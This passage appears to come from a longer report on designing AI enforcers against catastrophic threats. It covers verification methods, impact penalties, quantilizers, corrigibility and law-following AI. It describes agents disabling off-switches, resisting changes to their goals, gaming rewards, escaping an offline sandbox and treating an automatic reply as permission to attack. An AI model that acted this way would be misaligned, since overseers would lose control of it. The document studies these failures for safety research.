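- The owner exposes two films in advance with the inverse image of a warhead and seals each in a box.
- One box goes behind a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the other goes behind the object under inspection.
- Radiation passes through both objects onto the films. Where an object matches the inverse image, the film turns a flat gray that shows nothing of the design.

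A cheating owner could prepare one film to match a fake. But if the inspector decides at random which box goes where, the owner has to guess, and goes undetected half the time. After ten rounds, the chance of going undetected is 1 in 1,024.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of such a protocol by experiment. The equipment never measures the secret, so nobody has to protect the secret afterwards. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every method that compares objects with a template is only as good as the template, since two identical fakes would match perfectly.

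Mathematical verification methods work on records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype in which a country publishes commitments, which are scrambled strings that fix the contents of a record without disclosing them. The country then proves that the hidden records obey the treaty. The prototype has run only in simulation, and its developers still have to adapt it to countries such as China and India.

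A company that makes DNA to order could use the same technique to prove that it had checked every order against a list of dangerous sequences. The enforcer would learn only whether the company had complied, which would be of no use to a tax office. But the proof would cover only recorded orders, so the company could evade it by using a second, unrecorded machine, much as Iraq evaded nuclear inspectors by using undeclared buildings. The technique would also miss weapons that nobody has invented yet, because there is no template for them, and weapons that people build at home, because those people keep no records to check.

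These methods also do not limit what a government can check for. It could use the same proof to check that nobody's computer held a banned pamphlet, while learning nothing about law-abiding people except that they had obeyed.

### What it may do

An alarm-only enforcer would detect and report, and people would do everything else. Bostrom's freedom tags work this way, since an officer decides what to do about a suspicious feed. If such a system went wrong, it could not freeze a bank account or send a drone.

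The influence an AI enforcer kept would depend partly on the form of its alarms. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, roughly as much as seven random letters. A system that can send only a name has almost no room to argue or mislead, while one that writes reports can persuade its readers. But a bare name gives the officer no evidence to check, so he must either trust it or investigate from the beginning.

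*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tests a related division of labor between language models. A strong model proposes actions, and a group of overseers, which can be weaker models, scores them. The overseers cannot act, but their scores can block an action. In a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had made hostile. However, those overseers watched a single agent, while an enforcer would watch billions of people, and somebody would have to deal with its alarms.

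If 8 million alarms arrive, officers will probably start approving them without reading, and the system will in effect be acting on its own. Even with few alarms, it could influence officers' decisions by leaving out information, much as the FBI's omissions influenced the judges in the Carter Page case. If officials have only hours of warning, they will also be tempted to let the system act first and seek approval afterward.

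The limit also depends on keeping the system away from other tools, which can fail. In September, an agent that OpenAI had designed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The limit also doesn't restrain the police who receive the alarms, and they could use them to investigate burglaries.

### What it aims at

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) explains that a designer who tries to make a goal safer by adding exceptions, such as "don't kill anyone" and then "don't imprison anyone", has to keep adding them as the system becomes more powerful. Other proposals limit the length of the task, the size of its effects or how hard the system searches for the best action.

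An enforcer could be limited to small tasks with a fixed end, such as checking this week's orders at forty named suppliers and reporting any matches by Friday. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a training method that could support this. Called "myopic" training, it makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a short horizon, so it never rewards a plan whose benefits come later. In a 2025 test, combining this kind of training with approval of the agents' steps prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step ways to cheat. The difficulty for an enforcer is that plots can take months, and renewing a weekly task indefinitely turns it into a permanent mandate.

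**Impact penalties.** Armstrong and Levinstein propose that an AI maximize U = u − μR, where u is its score on the task, R measures how far the world differs from one in which the AI was never switched on, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. To estimate R, the AI would compare the probabilities of millions or billions of unrelated facts in the two worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing many of these facts.

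Measuring an AI's impact against a world in which it did not act suits a spam filter much better than an enforcer. If an enforcer stops a plague that would have killed billions of people, its success counts as an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest loopholes for the effects that designers want, but a loophole for "preventing existential threats" would be as broad as the original goal.

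Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In symbols, the adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ is how well the AI could do on the i-th other goal after the action. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an enforcer has to stop a suspicious shipment and there are three other goals. Let λ be 0.67, the value in most of the experiments. The remaining numbers are invented.

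| Action | Task reward | Ability on the three other goals | Relative change | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 20, 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the shipment | 1 | 10, 17, 27 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Take over the port | 1 | 40, 80, 120 | 3 | −1.01 |

The AI loses reward for taking over the port because the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an AI that avoided being switched off would not be penalized, because staying on only increases what it can do.

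High stakes can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the designers value stopping the shipment at 1,000 because it may contain a pathogen, and holding the shipment works 99 percent of the time while taking over the port works 99.9 percent of the time. After the penalty, the expected scores are about 990 and 997, so the enforcer takes over the port. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on the task score for this reason, but a limit low enough to protect the port also makes the enforcer treat extinction as only moderately bad.

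The tests in *Conservative Agency* used tiny simulated grids in which an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, trapping a crate in a corner or disabling its own off-switch. The other goals could be random, and five of them were enough to prevent side effects in one of the grids. The simplest version still disabled the off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead, and disabling the switch now differed little from disabling it a moment later. Comparing the two paths over several steps makes the penalty much larger.

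Four years later, Naiff and Goel (2023) still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive" in *Low-impact agency*. Overman and Bayati don't need one because they replace the Q-values with their overseers' scores and adjust λ after every action. If the target is one violation in 100 actions and the adjustment rate is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.099 and a clean action lowers it by 0.001. Ninety-nine clean actions cancel one violation, so the long-run rate settles near the target. Overman and Bayati prove that this works even if an adversary chooses the situations, and the rates in their experiments closely matched the targets. But the proof assumes that a cautious enough system will fall back on a safe default, and doing nothing isn't safe for an enforcer facing a real plot. The method also learns from violations only after they happen, so it can't help if the first one kills everyone.

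Jessica Taylor proposed **quantilizers** in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which illustrates the problem they address with an AI that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the range of things human officers do in a given situation. It ranks those actions by expected value and picks at random from the top slice, say the best 1 percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably fine, but someone searching for the most extreme apple might choose the rotten one.

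If the method picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. Suppose the base policy does harm once in a million actions and q is 1 percent. The top 1 percent of a million actions contains 10,000, so even if the harmful action is among them, a random pick selects it only once in 10,000 times. The risk is at most one in 10,000 however badly the designers specified the goal.

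A limit of one harmful decision in 10,000 still allows 800 harmful decisions from an enforcer that makes 8 million. A quantilizer's limit is also useless if the base policy it copies is bad. In the first audit of the FBI's searches of surveillance data, 18 percent were improper. If a quantilizer copied the top 10 percent of such searches, the upper bound on its share of improper searches would be 180 percent, which is no limit at all. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy base policy would come from, and there is no obvious one in the history of security agencies.

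Google DeepMind's researchers expect quantilizers to sacrifice too much performance, though this is a prediction rather than a test result. The loss would be greatest against a new kind of threat, because a quantilizer rarely does anything that its base policy rarely does. The 2022 paper's results on power-seeking also extend to quantilizers, so sampling makes extreme actions rarer but does not remove the tendency to seek power.

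### Whom it obeys

An enforcer with a flawed goal would be less dangerous if people could stop it. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from Thornley's earlier definition, in which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press. The paper drops the ban on causing the press, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage its own shutdown. It also limits the duty to shut down to particular circumstances.

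It is hard to define when an AI enforcer should obey a request to shut down. If it obeys every request, anyone plotting a catastrophe could disable it by bribing one operator. If it obeys only legitimate requests, it has to decide which ones are legitimate, and a system with reason to keep running is a poor judge of that.

The off-switch game, a standard model, shows when an agent gains by letting people stop it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person who may stop it. If its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, acting at once is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 5 because the person blocks the action when it is bad. If instead the agent is 99 percent sure that its action is good, and the person wrongly blocks one good action in twenty, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4. A confident agent with a fallible overseer can therefore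 do better by acting at once.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a design that is exactly corrigible in a one-round version of this game where the agent and the person each see only part of the situation. Over longer periods, and for agents that create copies of themselves, the paper proves only that the chance of breaking a safety rule stays below a bound, which depends on how accurately the agent has learned its values. This bound is useful, but nobody can measure the learning error for an emergency that has never occurred. A deployed agent also needs a real overseer. In AISI's September simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission to attack.

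A perfectly corrigible enforcer would also obey people who wanted to misuse it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes agents that are loyal to the people or bodies they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It warns that a government staffed by "AI henchmen" would be much more prone to tyranny, because human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. Suing afterwards gives little protection, since immunity rules often shield governments and their officials.

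Earlier writers imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and co-authors argue that such translation is no longer necessary, because current models can read laws in ordinary language, search for the relevant ones and might consult a lawyer in hard cases. AI companies already instruct their agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, traces the proposal for law-following AI to the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law on the boss's orders is still responsible. But a model that can read a law won't necessarily obey it, and the 2025 article argues that agents will not follow the law by default. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following systems only "plausibly desirable".

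Some cases of mission creep would have gone differently with a law-following AI system. It should have refused to turn the bank customers' health codes red in Zhengzhou, since the national authority said such changes were absolutely forbidden. The NSA's phone-records program is a much harder case because a secret court had approved it. A system that deferred to the court would have collected everyone's records for years. To refuse, it would have had to put its own reading of "relevant" above a judge's.

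Laws are written with human limits in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at a machine's speed and scale. An officer who notes who walks past on one street does not threaten anyone's liberty, but an AI enforcer that did this on every street would have a record of everyone's movements, perhaps without breaking a law.

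### Who may rewrite the definition

All of these designs except corrigibility require someone to define what the enforcer is looking for, and nobody can yet specify "existential threat" for a machine. Engineers usually train a system on examples, but there are no examples of human extinction to learn from. They could reward something measurable instead, but this tends to go wrong. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that had to minimize the number of dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Similarly, an enforcer rewarded for recording few threats could stop looking for them, and one rewarded for each threat it stopped could start counting burglars as threats.

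Thorstad's confidence in language models suggests that a capable model might be able to apply the words "existential threat" as a sensible person would, without a formal definition. That might prevent absurd readings like the bucket, but someone would still have to write down an answer for cases where sensible people disagree, such as whether a permanent halt to technology is a catastrophe or a rescue.

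Whoever can rewrite the definition of what an AI enforcer must prevent can widen its mandate. Removing the power to rewrite it would prevent this, but it would also make every mistake in the first version permanent, a form of the lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. An enforcer may also come to resist changes to the definition on its own. Tarsney lists keeping one's final goals intact among the standard examples of convergent goals, because an agent that lets others change its goals is less likely to achieve them. Corrigibility research tries to remove that resistance, but this leaves whoever controls the corrections in control of the mandate.

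A partial answer is to make the enforcer's mandate easier to narrow than to widen. With the five keyholders from the earlier example, any two could remove an item from the enforcer's list, but adding one would take all five. On the same assumptions, wrongful additions and blocked removals would both be very rare. However, a wrongful removal would succeed about 8 percent of the time, which would be very serious if the item were a pathogen.

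The rule also assumes that everyone can tell whether a change is narrowing or widening. An exemption for government laboratories would shorten the list, and two keyholders could pass it, but it would free the organizations best able to build the weapon.
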